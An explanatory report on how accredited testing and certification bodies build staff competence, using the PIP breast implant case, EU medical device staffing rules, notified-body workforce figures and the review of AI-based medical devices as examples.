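# How accredited testing bodies build and keep expertise in fast-moving technologies

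## How testing bodies are accredited and what competence means

Conformity assessment is the checking of products, processes or organisations against set requirements. Laws in many sectors depend on it. Before a radio, a car or a medical implant goes on sale, an organisation outside both the manufacturer and the government has often examined it. Such an organisation is formally called a conformity assessment body, or more plainly a testing body.

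The maker of a complicated product nearly always knows more about it than outside testers do. If the testers don't understand the technology, their certificate is worth little, and a buyer or regulator can't easily tell. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the testing body and formally recognises it as competent for stated tasks.

Five terms are easy to mix up. Testing means measuring a characteristic of an item, such as the strength of its radio signal, by a defined procedure. Inspection means examining a product, process, service or installation against requirements. Certification is a formal statement, based on a review of the evidence, that a product, person or management system meets a standard. Accreditation is a judgement about the testing body, not a product. Designation is a government's decision to let a testing body carry out checks that a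 law requires.

### One product through the chain

A new Wi-Fi router for the US market needs certification under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. The developer sends samples to a laboratory, which measures the router's emissions. Since July 2017, the laboratory has had to be an accredited one that the FCC recognises, according to A2LA, a US accreditation body. The change followed the FCC's *Report and Order*, which extended compulsory accreditation to every laboratory that tests equipment for certification.

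A laboratory's accreditation covers only what its scope lists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs one accreditation programme, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2005* (2019) for one laboratory company in Fremont, California, is 40 pages long and lists individual test chambers by letter and street address.

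The test results then go to a telecommunication certification body, a product certifier with authority to issue the FCC's grant of certification. This certifier must be accredited and backed by an accredited laboratory. To be designated, it sends NIST the certificates and scopes of accreditation for both, along with its accreditor's assessment report, the list of deficiencies the accreditor found, and an account of how it corrected them, as NIST sets out in its instructions to applicants. NIST then designates the certifier to the FCC. After the router goes on sale, the certifier must still carry out surveillance of products it has approved. The FCC can impose sanctions for poor work without taking away the certifier's authority altogether.

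So the chain runs from developer to testing body to accreditation body to government. Accreditation bodies mostly check one another through peer evaluation. On 1 January 2026, a new world body, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), took over this work from two older associations. It runs an arrangement under which members recognise each other's accreditations. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, the new organisation's first members include 156 accreditation bodies.

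The developer usually pays the testing body, which pays fees to its accreditor, so money from the party being examined reaches both. Economists have measured how this arrangement affects findings in other kinds of inspection.

### What the standards require of staff

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish the standards that accreditors use. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 to product certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17011 to the accreditors themselves.

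Under ISO/IEC 17025 a laboratory must write down what it requires of every function that can influence a result: education, qualifications, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience. A2LA compares this to drafting a job posting for each position, including the salespeople who review contracts and the clerks who handle test items. The laboratory must then have procedures, and keep records, for six things:

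- setting the competence requirements
- selecting staff
- training them
- supervising them
- authorising them to work alone
- monitoring their competence afterwards

Each laboratory decides how to train, authorise and monitor its staff. In A2LA's examples, one laboratory might authorise a technician after a month of training and two weeks of supervision, and another after ten successful runs of a test in a row. Monitoring might happen once a year, or every quarter where the work is risky. Assessors look for records of all this. *Personnel* (2022), a set of training slides for auditors from another accreditor, PJLA, lists job descriptions, interview notes, training agendas and an authorisation matrix as the evidence to expect. These demands are modest, yet staff competence is among the ten areas where A2LA most often finds laboratories falling short.

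The standard sets no minimum degree or years of experience. Each laboratory sets its own competence requirements, and the accreditor checks that they are sensible and that the laboratory follows them. This allows the same standard to cover soil chemistry and radio engineering. But in a young field, where people haven't yet agreed on what a good tester needs to know, the laboratory's own guess becomes the criterion. EU medical device law, by contrast, specifies the experience that individual reviewers must have.

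ISO/IEC 17065 covers the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of product certifiers. Governments often add their own requirements. The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 2.962, requires a certifier to have expert knowledge of the regulations for each product it wants to certify and the technical ability to test that product itself. The certifier must also be able to recognise when a regulation or test procedure needs interpreting. This last requirement is unusual because it concerns the limits of the certifier's own knowledge, and it matters most for products that the rule's drafters never saw. ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, opened the final draft of a new edition for public comment until 28 October 2026.

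Accreditation bodies have similar duties regarding their own staff's competence. ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017) requires them to set competence criteria, authorise staff before they start, keep records of their training and performance, and observe each assessor at work at least every three years unless there is good evidence that the assessor remains competent. Most of the knowledge the standard lists concerns how to carry out an assessment, such as interviewing, report-writing, running meetings and knowing the accreditation rules. The assessment team as a whole must know enough about the specific scope to judge reliably. If it lacks that knowledge, the accreditor can add a technical expert, a specialist who works under an assessor's responsibility and needs no assessor training. For a new technology, the assessment depends heavily on whether such a person exists, is willing to take part, and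 doesn't work for the developer or a rival laboratory.

### How accreditors check competence

An assessment begins with an application that states the scope the testing body wants. The accreditor must then check whether it has the people to judge that scope before it continues. Next, an assessment team reads the testing body's documents, and the accreditor can stop the process there if the documents are poor enough.

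The assessment team then visits the testing body and examines a sample of its activities, locations and staff, chosen according to risk. It interviews people, reads past case files and, where it can, witnesses the work by watching the testing body carry out a real test or audit. ISO requires an accreditor that skips witnessing to justify the omission. The testing body must give the team access to its premises, staff and records, and its contracts must require clients to admit the assessors when an audit takes place at the client's site. If the team finds a nonconformity, the testing body must analyse the cause and fix the problem by a deadline. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation.

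Documents and visits show whether a laboratory works in an orderly way. Proficiency testing gets closer to whether its answers are right. Several laboratories measure the same or similar items, and an organiser evaluates each against criteria fixed in advance. Suppose the organiser sends portions of one soil sample to ten laboratories and knows that the soil holds 50 micrograms of a pesticide per kilogram. A common way to score each laboratory is

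$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ the assigned value and $\sigma$ the spread that the organiser accepts among competent laboratories. With $\sigma = 5$, a laboratory that reports 58 scores 1.6, and one that reports 67 scores 3.4. By convention a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011 recognised proficiency testing as an accreditation activity for the first time, and NIST changed the regulations for its own programme to match (Federal Register, 2020). Proficiency testing requires several laboratories that perform the same test, and an item that stays the same as it travels between them, so a laboratory that has invented a test for a new kind of product has no other laboratory to compare results with.

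Accreditation runs in cycles of no more than five years, each ending with a full reassessment. Some national bodies use four-year cycles and others five. Within a cycle, the accreditor must assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. It must also visit the site at least every two years, unless it can justify another technique such as a remote assessment. It can make extra visits after a complaint or a major change. If a technology goes through a new generation every six months, up to four generations can pass between visits.

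The standards change even more slowly. A new edition of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, was published on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to adopt it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from UKAS, Britain's national accreditor. Some may therefore work under the 2012 edition until 2029.

### Fixed and flexible scope

Under a fixed scope, the accreditor lists each activity for which it has found the testing body competent, and the testing body can claim accreditation only for those activities. Steffen (2002), in *The flexible scope of accreditation*, noted that a rigid scope can stop a laboratory from responding quickly when customers need a modified method. A flexible scope instead sets boundaries within which the testing body may add or change activities without asking the accreditor first.

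UKAS (2019) illustrates the difference with a laboratory that has a standard method for measuring a range of pesticides in soil. A customer asks about a new pesticide for which the laboratory has not validated the method (shown by experiment that it gives sound results).

A laboratory whose fixed scope names each pesticide must validate its method for a new pesticide and then apply for an extension. The accreditor checks that it has someone able to judge the application, chooses how to assess it based on the risk, and examines the evidence. Someone outside the assessment team makes the decision, and the accreditor updates the laboratory's schedule of accreditation. Until then, the laboratory can't report results for that pesticide as accredited. The customer's deadline may have passed by that time. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditors, gives this as one reason for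 flexible scopes in its binding *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023).

With a flexible scope the accreditor does most of its work beforehand. It assesses how the laboratory develops, validates and approves methods, preferably on real examples, and it interviews the people responsible. With a newcomer it may grant a fixed scope first and add flexibility after it has seen several changes handled well. When the customer calls, the laboratory goes through these steps itself:

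1. Staff check that the request falls inside the boundaries, and tell the customer that no accredited report can go out until the method is ready.
2. They confirm that the laboratory has the equipment and the qualified people for the job.
3. They validate the method for the new pesticide, following a protocol written in advance.
4. A person whom management has authorised for this task reviews the data and approves the method.
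5. The laboratory adds the pesticide to a list that outsiders can consult, issues its report, and informs the accreditor within an agreed time.

At the next visit, the accreditor picks some of these additions and checks their records. If the validation in step 3 fails, the laboratory must find out why and may have to agree new boundaries with the accreditor. If a laboratory misuses the flexibility, UKAS can suspend one activity, withdraw the flexibility or suspend the laboratory's accreditation entirely. The laboratory must also write to every affected customer to explain that earlier reports fell outside its scope.

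Flexible scope is the standard answer to technology that changes faster than the accreditation cycle, and accreditors apply it in some fast-moving fields. *Information about the regulations* (2026), a page from the Swedish accreditor Swedac, lists cybersecurity and batteries among the areas to which its flexible-scope rules relate. Flexible scope suits changes such as a new pesticide, which needs the same instruments, the same skills and the same idea of what a good measurement is. UKAS won't accept it for a new analytical technique, or for a certifier taking on a new certification scheme, because the body has not yet shown competence in the key components. European Accreditation tells its members to consider how familiar they are with the activity, and acknowledges that for emerging activities the competence requirements "may not yet be fully known". Testers who must invent new kinds of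 test for a technology therefore have to take the slow route, with an accreditor that has little to judge them by.

Flexibility also depends on a few individuals. Accreditors must consider how stable the technical staff is before granting flexibility, among other factors, and UKAS wants prompt notice when the people who authorise new methods change. If two senior engineers leave for a developer, the laboratory may no longer have the judgement that the accreditor relied on, even though it still has its certificate.

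### The competence gap

The handbook for NIST's accreditation programme (NIST, 2020) defines competence narrowly, as a laboratory's ability to carry out tests according to specified standards and to produce accurate, technically valid data that are fit for purpose. A laboratory can fully meet this definition and still know far less about a product than its developer does, a difference known as the competence gap.

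The gap has three parts. The first is staff, because the testing body has to find, train and keep people who understand the technology, while developers want the same people and can often pay them more. The second is how much proprietary material those people can see, such as source code, design files or test records, since even an excellent engineer can miss a fault that only this material would reveal. The third is accreditation, because the accreditor has to know enough about the field to tell a competent testing body from one that only keeps good records.

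Accreditation does little to give a testing body access to the technology it tests. ISO/IEC 17011 gives the accreditor the right to see the testing body's files and talk to its staff, but it gives nobody the right to see the developer's source code. The testing body has to get that right from a law or from its contract with the developer, who is also its customer.

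## Medical devices: the breast implant scandal and the rules on who may review a device

A testing body can miss a fraud in a factory even when it has the legal right to enter and read the records. From 2002 to 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a silicone gel that no authority had approved. Throughout that period, the German certification group TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, certified PIP's quality system. A notified body is a testing body that an EU member state has designated for checks under EU product law.

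French judges have spent more than a decade deciding what TÜV Rheinland's auditors should have noticed, and their cases have produced an unusually detailed record of what the auditors did. The EU has since replaced the law the auditors worked under with one that specifies, role by role, the education and experience a notified body's staff must have.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, PIP asked TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, which covered the design, manufacture and final inspection of its implants. From 2004 TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the implant's design, because the EU had moved breast implants into class III, its highest-risk category. TÜV Rheinland first approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. PIP submitted its implant design on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate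 on 15 March, 19 days later. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. A sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, supplied auditors for the factory visits.

TÜV Rheinland told the court that in an audit of this kind, auditors review documents, question employees and follow a few randomly chosen batches to see whether the company does what its written procedures require. Auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, the routine visit between certifications.

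According to the commercial court in Toulon, which heard the first claims, TÜV Rheinland never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. It gave PIP's management notice of each visit, and it never visited NuSil, the American company that made the approved gel. Its auditors looked at the purchasing department but didn't compare the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made.

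TÜV Rheinland doesn't dispute the lack of product tests. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the company's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

### How the fraud came to light

PIP began using its own gel in October 2002. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, described the gel as homemade and cheap, and said the motive was to save money. PIP gave the auditors complete paperwork for the approved gel. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved materials from its computer records, and its employees hid those materials when they learned an audit was coming.

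But PIP did not alter its records of NuSil purchases. Criminal investigators later found that these purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

By TÜV Rheinland's account, patient complaints gave little early warning. It told the courts that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the certification file. TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. The gel could inflame tissue and the implants might rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed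 as a precaution.

A criminal court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. The criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, and that finding became final in 2018. The civil courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland, though deceived, had also been careless.

### What the courts decided

Six distributors and about 1,700 women sued TÜV Rheinland in Toulon. In 2013 the commercial court there held it liable and ordered it to pay each woman about $3,300, according to FDAnews, a trade publication on medical regulation. On 2 July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision, ruling that a notified body did not have to take samples or test implants already on the market.

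Meanwhile a German woman named Schmitt, who had had her PIP implants removed on medical advice, was claiming €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Her case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the law, however, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported the judgment simply as a defeat for Schmitt. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, read it as placing responsibility first on the manufacturer while leaving room to extend it to the notified body.

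National courts then applied the same ruling to the same fraud but reached opposite results. German courts rejected every claim, in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed lawsuits, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The German judges concluded that TÜV Rheinland had done its duty and couldn't have detected the fraud with the means available to a private body.

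French courts, by contrast, slowly moved toward holding TÜV Rheinland liable. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 judgment that had cleared the company, as Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reported. It held that a notified body faced with signs of non-compliance must check the devices or the records of raw material purchases, or visit without warning. Three appeal courts then ruled within a few months of one another in 2021. Versailles decided in the company's favour. Aix-en-Provence, hearing a separate group of claims, decided against it on 11 February, and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called this the first time an appeal court had recognised the company's liability. In May, Paris limited the company's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

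On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation settled the question of fault, at least in the Aix case. The records that the auditors said they had checked showed no purchases from NuSil in 2004, despite 20,000 finished implants. This was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The judges reasoned that such a visit would have exposed the gel, because employees hid it only when they knew auditors were coming. Simply asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have been enough. The court found TÜV Rheinland France at fault too, because its auditors had taken part in the same checks.

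The court nevertheless cancelled the order on damages. The Aix judges had made TÜV Rheinland pay damages for all the implants sold from April 2001, although they had found that the fraud started in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the anomaly at the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The auditors could not have caused harm that happened before there was anything to find. The court sent this part of the case to the appeal court in Lyon.

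Courts have continued to award compensation to individual women in separate proceedings. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In the latest ruling, in January 2026, the Toulon commercial court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to French regional press reports relayed by Ground News (2026).

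### Expertise, access or duty

Lack of access doesn't look like the main problem. The directive obliged the manufacturer to allow all necessary inspections, and it allowed the notified body to arrive unannounced and have tests carried out. TÜV Rheinland did neither, so the factory had time to prepare for its inspections.

Expertise is harder to judge. An auditor didn't need to understand silicone chemistry to notice that PIP had made 20,000 gel implants in a year when it bought no gel. TÜV Rheinland answered that the comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from a long list of raw materials, including other NuSil products, then separate this type of implant from PIP's other types and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That would be a fair objection if the shortfall had been 10%, but it is much weaker for a whole year without purchases.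 If the auditors lacked a skill, it was knowing which two numbers to compare.

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the claimants' lawyers also attacked the French subsidiary's competence, saying it was not technically authorised to carry out the audits its parent company had delegated to it. The Cour de cassation accepted the subcontracting as lawful and saw no need to examine whether the subsidiary had the required competence, so the French litigation left that question largely unresolved.

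The limits of TÜV Rheinland's duty explain most of its failure to detect the fraud. It understood its job as checking procedures, and the EU Court of Justice agreed that it did not have to investigate further until evidence of a problem appeared. But when a fraud is competent, only someone who investigates further will find that evidence. The French courts resolved this by holding that an anomaly in records the auditors had in front of them counts as evidence, whether or not they noticed it. The German courts did not think the auditors could have found the fraud. That view has some merit, because the French findings rest on figures that criminal investigators compiled afterwards with far stronger powers.

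### What the new rules require

The EU replaced the 1993 directive with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Its Annex VII lists the requirements notified bodies must meet. The EU amended the annex in 2026, but the account below follows the 2017 text.

Several of its requirements address the gaps in the PIP audits. Notified bodies must now plan for unannounced on-site audits. They must sample devices and verify that what the factory makes matches the technical documentation. Their audits must cover purchasing controls, and they must audit a supplier on site if it significantly affects the finished device and the manufacturer can't show enough control over that supplier. They must also carry liability insurance in proportion to the risk of the devices they certify.

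The annex also requires a notified body to have "permanent availability" of enough staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant devices and technologies, for every type of device in its designation. The body doesn't have to employ every specialist itself, but it must fill some roles with its own employees.

| Role | Main requirements | Can an outside contractor do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviewer, who examines the technical file | A relevant degree; four years' work in healthcare products or related activities, two of them with the device or technology or on the scientific aspects under review | Parts of a review, but not the whole |
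| Site auditor, who examines the quality system | A relevant degree; four years' work in the same fields, two of them in quality management; training in how to challenge a quality system | Parts of an audit, but not the whole |
| Clinician | Clinical expertise and the ability to challenge the manufacturer's clinical data | Yes, if the body can't employ one |
| Person who sets criteria and authorises colleagues | Broad knowledge of device law and technology, with experience of assessments inside a notified body | No |
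| Final reviewer and decision-maker | As a group, comprehensive experience of assessments and of the devices under review | No |

ISO/IEC 17025 leaves such criteria to each laboratory, but EU law requires a reviewer of heart valves to have two years of experience with them or the science behind them. A notified body can depart from the EU criteria only in exceptional cases, and must then justify the reviewer's authorisation to the national authority that supervises it.

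The subcontracting rules are meant to keep judgement inside the organisation. A notified body may hire outside experts for defined parts of an assessment, but its own staff must choose those experts, check their qualifications, monitor their work and make the final decision. It may not hand audits to another auditing or certification organisation, and its contractors may not subcontract further. For novel, invasive and implantable devices, the body needs enough in-house competence in each product area to lead the assessment and to judge whether an outside expert's opinion is sound. This last requirement is demanding in a young technology, and it means a body can't make up for its own lack of knowledge by hiring an outside expert for each file.

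TÜV Rheinland's use of its French sister company would be questionable under these rules, although the annex allows staff of related companies to work on assessments if they meet the same requirements. The rules are stricter for the people who authorise reviewers and make final decisions. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), guidance from a committee of member state representatives, interprets "employed" as having an employment contract with the notified body, working under its control and reporting directly to it, which excludes staff on loan from another company. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it reflects how the authorities that designate notified bodies interpret the law.

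Because the evidence for a device is often medical, at least one "internal clinician" must take part throughout the process. This person decides when a file needs a specialist, trains the outside specialists in the rules, questions the manufacturer's clinical data, and gives a clinical judgement on what the specialists have written. A notified body that can't employ a clinician may contract one if it explains why and gives that person the same information and the same place in its internal process as an employee. A contracted clinician can make a recommendation but can't make the final decision.

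Notified bodies must run a continuous training programme and a system for staff to exchange experience. They must also review each person's competence regularly and write a training plan to fill any gaps. The Coordination Group expects them to define criteria for keeping an authorisation as well as for getting one, and to apply these criteria to contractors too. Annex VII also requires bodies to rotate the members of assessment teams "at appropriate intervals".

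### Authorising one reviewer

A 2017 EU implementing regulation sorts medical devices into categories, each with a code. MDA codes cover active devices, which need a power source, and MDN codes cover non-active ones. A breast implant falls under MDN 1104, for soft tissue implants. Other codes cover special characteristics, such as the use of software, and manufacturing technologies. A notified body's designation lists the codes it may assess, much as a laboratory's scope lists its tests, and the body authorises each reviewer for particular codes.

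Suppose a notified body wants to authorise a biomedical engineer as a product reviewer for MDN 1104. She has worked at the body for four years but never for an implant manufacturer or in a hospital. Her authorisation might go as follows:

1. The body confirms her degree and her four years in healthcare products or related activities. Auditing and research both count.
2. It then looks for two years with the technology itself. Because all her experience comes from inside a notified body, the guidance suggests accepting at least five full assessments of technical files under the relevant code, spread over at least two years.
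3. It checks which devices those five files concerned. If a code covers a broad range of products and she has seen only one kind, the body must limit her authorisation.
4. It identifies what training she still needs, for example on a standard that has changed since her first file.
5. An employee with the power to authorise others checks that she meets all the criteria, documents the evidence and signs.

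An engineer who had spent two years designing soft tissue implants could complete the second step immediately, but the body would still have to train her in the law and in assessment.

The guidance describes another procedure for reviewers whose experience isn't well documented. For instance, a reviewer may have held the same code at a different notified body that kept no detailed evidence, and the new employer can't simply copy the old authorisation. The guidance suggests reviews under close supervision, such as a "mirror review", in which the newcomer and an experienced reviewer assess the same file at the same time. The experienced reviewer then evaluates and documents the quality of the newcomer's work. At least five of the supervised reviews should be full assessments.

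Training people this way takes a lot of staff time, since each of the five files occupies two reviewers. It also depends on how many files arrive. A body that receives two applications a year under a given code needs two and a half years to give one trainee five files, and five years to do the same for two trainees. This makes reviewers of rare or very new devices the hardest to train. A body that has never assessed a type of device has no experienced colleague to do the mirroring, so it has to recruit from outside.

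The regulation doesn't specify how many reviewers a body needs. The Coordination Group's minimum is one authorised person per code and role at the time of the joint assessment, the inspection by national and EU experts that comes before designation. It recommends two, and the inspectors may formally note any code that has only one. They expect two by the time of the body's reassessment. One person can hold several codes, so a body doesn't need two new employees for each code. But a body with only one reviewer for MDN 1104 can no longer assess breast implants if that person resigns.

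### Hiring from industry while guarding against it

Notified bodies can most reliably find people with two years' experience of a device by hiring from companies that make it. The Coordination Group's guidance says they "should usually hire staff who previously worked in those areas". Annex VII also bars a client's former employees and consultants from assessing that client, or any company in the same group, for three years. Under the guidance, staff may never assess a device they personally helped to design or manufacture.

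The two requirements conflict most in specialised fields. If four companies in the world make a certain implant, a reviewer with industry experience of it has probably worked for one of them, and for three years can't assess that company's implant, the one they know best. If the body has only one reviewer for the code, it can't take on the former employer's files unless it brings in another qualified person. The expected two reviewers per code make the three-year bar workable, provided that they don't come from the same company.

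Working for the remaining three raises a separate problem, because they compete with the reviewer's old employer. An earlier EU regulation set fixed waiting periods for former consultants in such cases. The current one doesn't, but the Coordination Group still expects each body to identify and resolve conflicts involving competitors, suppliers and authorised representatives. It also wants bodies to consider shareholdings and relatives' interests, and it doesn't accept a signed declaration as sufficient. A reviewer's salary may not depend on the results of assessments, and according to the guidance, even a bonus tied to general objectives can be a problem if it tracks the average result.

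The three-year bar applies to people who arrive from a client but not to reviewers who leave to join one, even though they may have had that job in mind while assessing the company's file.

The five-file route lets a body train reviewers entirely in-house, which avoids the conflict of interest. These reviewers have read many files about factories but may never have worked in one. Factory experience might have mattered in the PIP case, since somebody who had bought raw materials for a production line would probably have known to ask for the quantities. A body that uses both in-house trainees and people from industry is better off than one that relies on either group alone.

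### How many assessors there are

Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* that its members had 3,358 full-time-equivalent employees and 741 full-time-equivalent contractors working on assessments in 2025. Two half-time reviewers count as one full-time equivalent. The number of full-time-equivalent employees was 2,278 in 2021 and 3,631 in 2024.

Part of the growth up to 2024 came from new members. Team-NB had 21 members designated under the new regulation in 2021 and 39 in 2024, so the average body grew much less than the total suggests. In 2025, membership rose to 41, but the number of employees in assessment fell by 8% and contractors by 21%, so the average body shrank by even more. Team-NB called it the first decrease in employees in more than ten years. The figures don't separate layoffs from resignations.

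A wider count of 53 bodies found 4,897 full-time equivalents in assessment at the end of 2025, compared with Team-NB's 3,358. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted. Adding Team-NB's contractors brings its total to 4,099, which leaves a gap of about 800. Team-NB also covers fewer bodies. It says its survey covers all 41 designated members, but the reported averages of 91 employees and 20 contractors per body match the totals only if about 37 bodies supplied staff numbers. The other 16 or so bodies in the wider count would need about 50 assessors each to close the gap, which is plausible given that the median body in Team-NB's survey has 22 employees and 15 contractors in assessment. Staff who work only on laboratory diagnostics, which a separate regulation covers, may explain some of the rest.

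Expertise can also be thin at a body of median size. It has to cover every code in its designation, with two people for each and separate qualifications for reviewing, auditing and deciding, while keeping staff away from companies they used to work for. A few large organisations have issued most of the certificates. By the end of 2025, 33 of the 41 bodies had issued fewer than 300, and two had issued more than 1,000.

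The survey points to a slowdown in new work, which may explain why bodies are shrinking now. Members had received 25,978 applications under the medical device regulation by the end of 2025. That is between 4,100 and 5,000 more than a year earlier, a range that reflects the two totals the survey gives for 2024. The increase during 2024 was at least 6,400. Members also issued fewer new certificates, about 4,300 in 2025 compared with 4,800 in 2024.

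Fewer assessors may be enough for that workload for a year or two, but testing bodies won't be able to rebuild the expertise quickly if applications pick up again. Training an assessor takes an estimated 12 to 18 months, and someone without industry experience of a technology needs at least two years under the five-file guideline. A body that laid off a reviewer at the end of 2025 and decided a year later to replace them might have no replacement until 2028.

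### Who causes the delays

Manufacturers complain that certification takes too long, and the notified bodies' own figures support them. In Team-NB's survey, the most common time to a new certificate was 13 to 18 months, at 48%. Another 22% took longer, and only 14% took less than six months. A fast review isn't necessarily a good one, as TÜV Rheinland's 19-day review of PIP's design in 2004 showed, but waiting a year and a half hurts companies with new products and patients who could use them.

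The bodies reply that they can't start on incomplete files. When Team-NB asked its members about the completeness of files in 2025, 65% of the answers were in the two lowest bands, which cover anything up to 50%, and 6% were in the band above 75%. In 2021, 79% of the answers were in the two lowest bands, so manufacturers have improved somewhat.

This evidence comes from one side of the argument, the bodies themselves, and they decide what counts as complete. It is still believable, because two thirds of their device clients are micro or small companies. These companies know more than the bodies about the product but often less about the regulations. A company of ten people may have an excellent device and no idea how to document it.

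Annex VII prohibits a notified body from offering consultancy to the companies it assesses. The Coordination Group lets the body explain what a manufacturer must fulfil, but not advise how to fulfil it. Before an application, the body may discuss timelines, fees, applicable standards and which documents to send. It may not look over a draft file or assess a mock-up, because that would count as advice. After an application, it can say that clinical data are missing or insufficient, but it can't design the study. The Coordination Group encourages "structured dialogues" within those limits, and it advises bodies to reuse earlier assessments of unchanged evidence.

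More staff would therefore shorten only part of the wait. At the end of 2025 Team-NB's members had about 12,000 more applications than certificates. Some of these applications will have been refused or withdrawn, and many of the others are waiting on the manufacturer. The survey doesn't show how much of the time each side takes, and that figure would settle the dispute.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules (COM(2025) 1023). It has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member state governments, adopt it. The 2026 amendments to Annex VII are separate. Lawmakers who want faster certificates face trade-offs, especially over the staff rules. Reducing the required two years of experience with a technology would let notified bodies authorise reviewers sooner, but those reviewers would know less about what they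 are reviewing. Letting notified bodies coach small manufacturers would improve the manufacturers' files, but the bodies would end up assessing their own advice.

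## Medical devices that contain AI

Notified bodies now review devices that use machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that an engineer wrote. To build a program that marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, a developer collects thousands of images that radiologists have labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The code contains no rules describing what pneumonia looks like, so a reviewer can't check the program by reading it.

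Two EU laws cover medical devices that contain AI. Notified bodies already certify these devices under the device regulation. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The EU has postponed these requirements for devices until 2028, but notified bodies have to prepare well before then.

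### What a reviewer has to judge

The AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers use validation data to make choices during development and testing data to measure the finished model. For the pneumonia program, a reviewer needs to know where the images came from, who labelled them, and what the developer did when two radiologists disagreed. The reviewer also has to check that no patient appears in both the training and the testing data, because a model can score well on a patient whose other images it was trained on. If most of the pneumonia images came from one hospital's portable scanner, the model may have learned to recognise the scanner, and its test score will stay high as long as the test images come from the same place. Someone who has reviewed X-ray machines for ten years may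 never have had to check for any of these problems.

Then there is performance across patient groups. Suppose the test data include 1,000 patients with pneumonia and the program finds 900 of them, or 90%. Of these patients, 900 are under 75, and the program finds 837 of them (93%). The other 100 are older, and it finds 63. The 90% is correct, and yet the program misses more than a third of the cases in the oldest patients. The reviewer also has to ask how far to trust the 63%. A rough 95% interval for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ patients is

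$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives about 9 percentage points either way for 100 patients. With only 20 older patients it would be 21 points, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 84%. In that case the developer doesn't have enough evidence to say anything useful about older patients.

Some comparisons need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets developers of high-risk AI use such data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't suffice. But the developer may not let other parties access the sensitive data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Other provisions of the Act give notified bodies access to data sets, so it's unclear whether their reviewers could rerun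 the comparison. If the developer has already deleted the data, reviewers can rely only on its report.

An implant's design may stay the same for years, while the developer of the pneumonia program might retrain it every few months. Retraining can raise the program's average score while making it worse for one group of patients. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, it exempts changes that the developer planned in advance and described in the original file. So the reviewer has to judge a plan for versions that don't exist yet, including what data the developer may add and which tests each version must pass.

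### Learning from 86 applications

Members of Team-NB issued 175 certificates for AI devices under the medical device regulation in 2025 and received 86 new applications, according to Team-NB (2026). They issued 8 more certificates and received 19 more applications under the separate regulation on laboratory diagnostics. Certificates rose by 40% from the year before, while applications fell by half. The rise in certificates mostly reflects a rise in applications in 2024, so the number of certificates will probably fall too.

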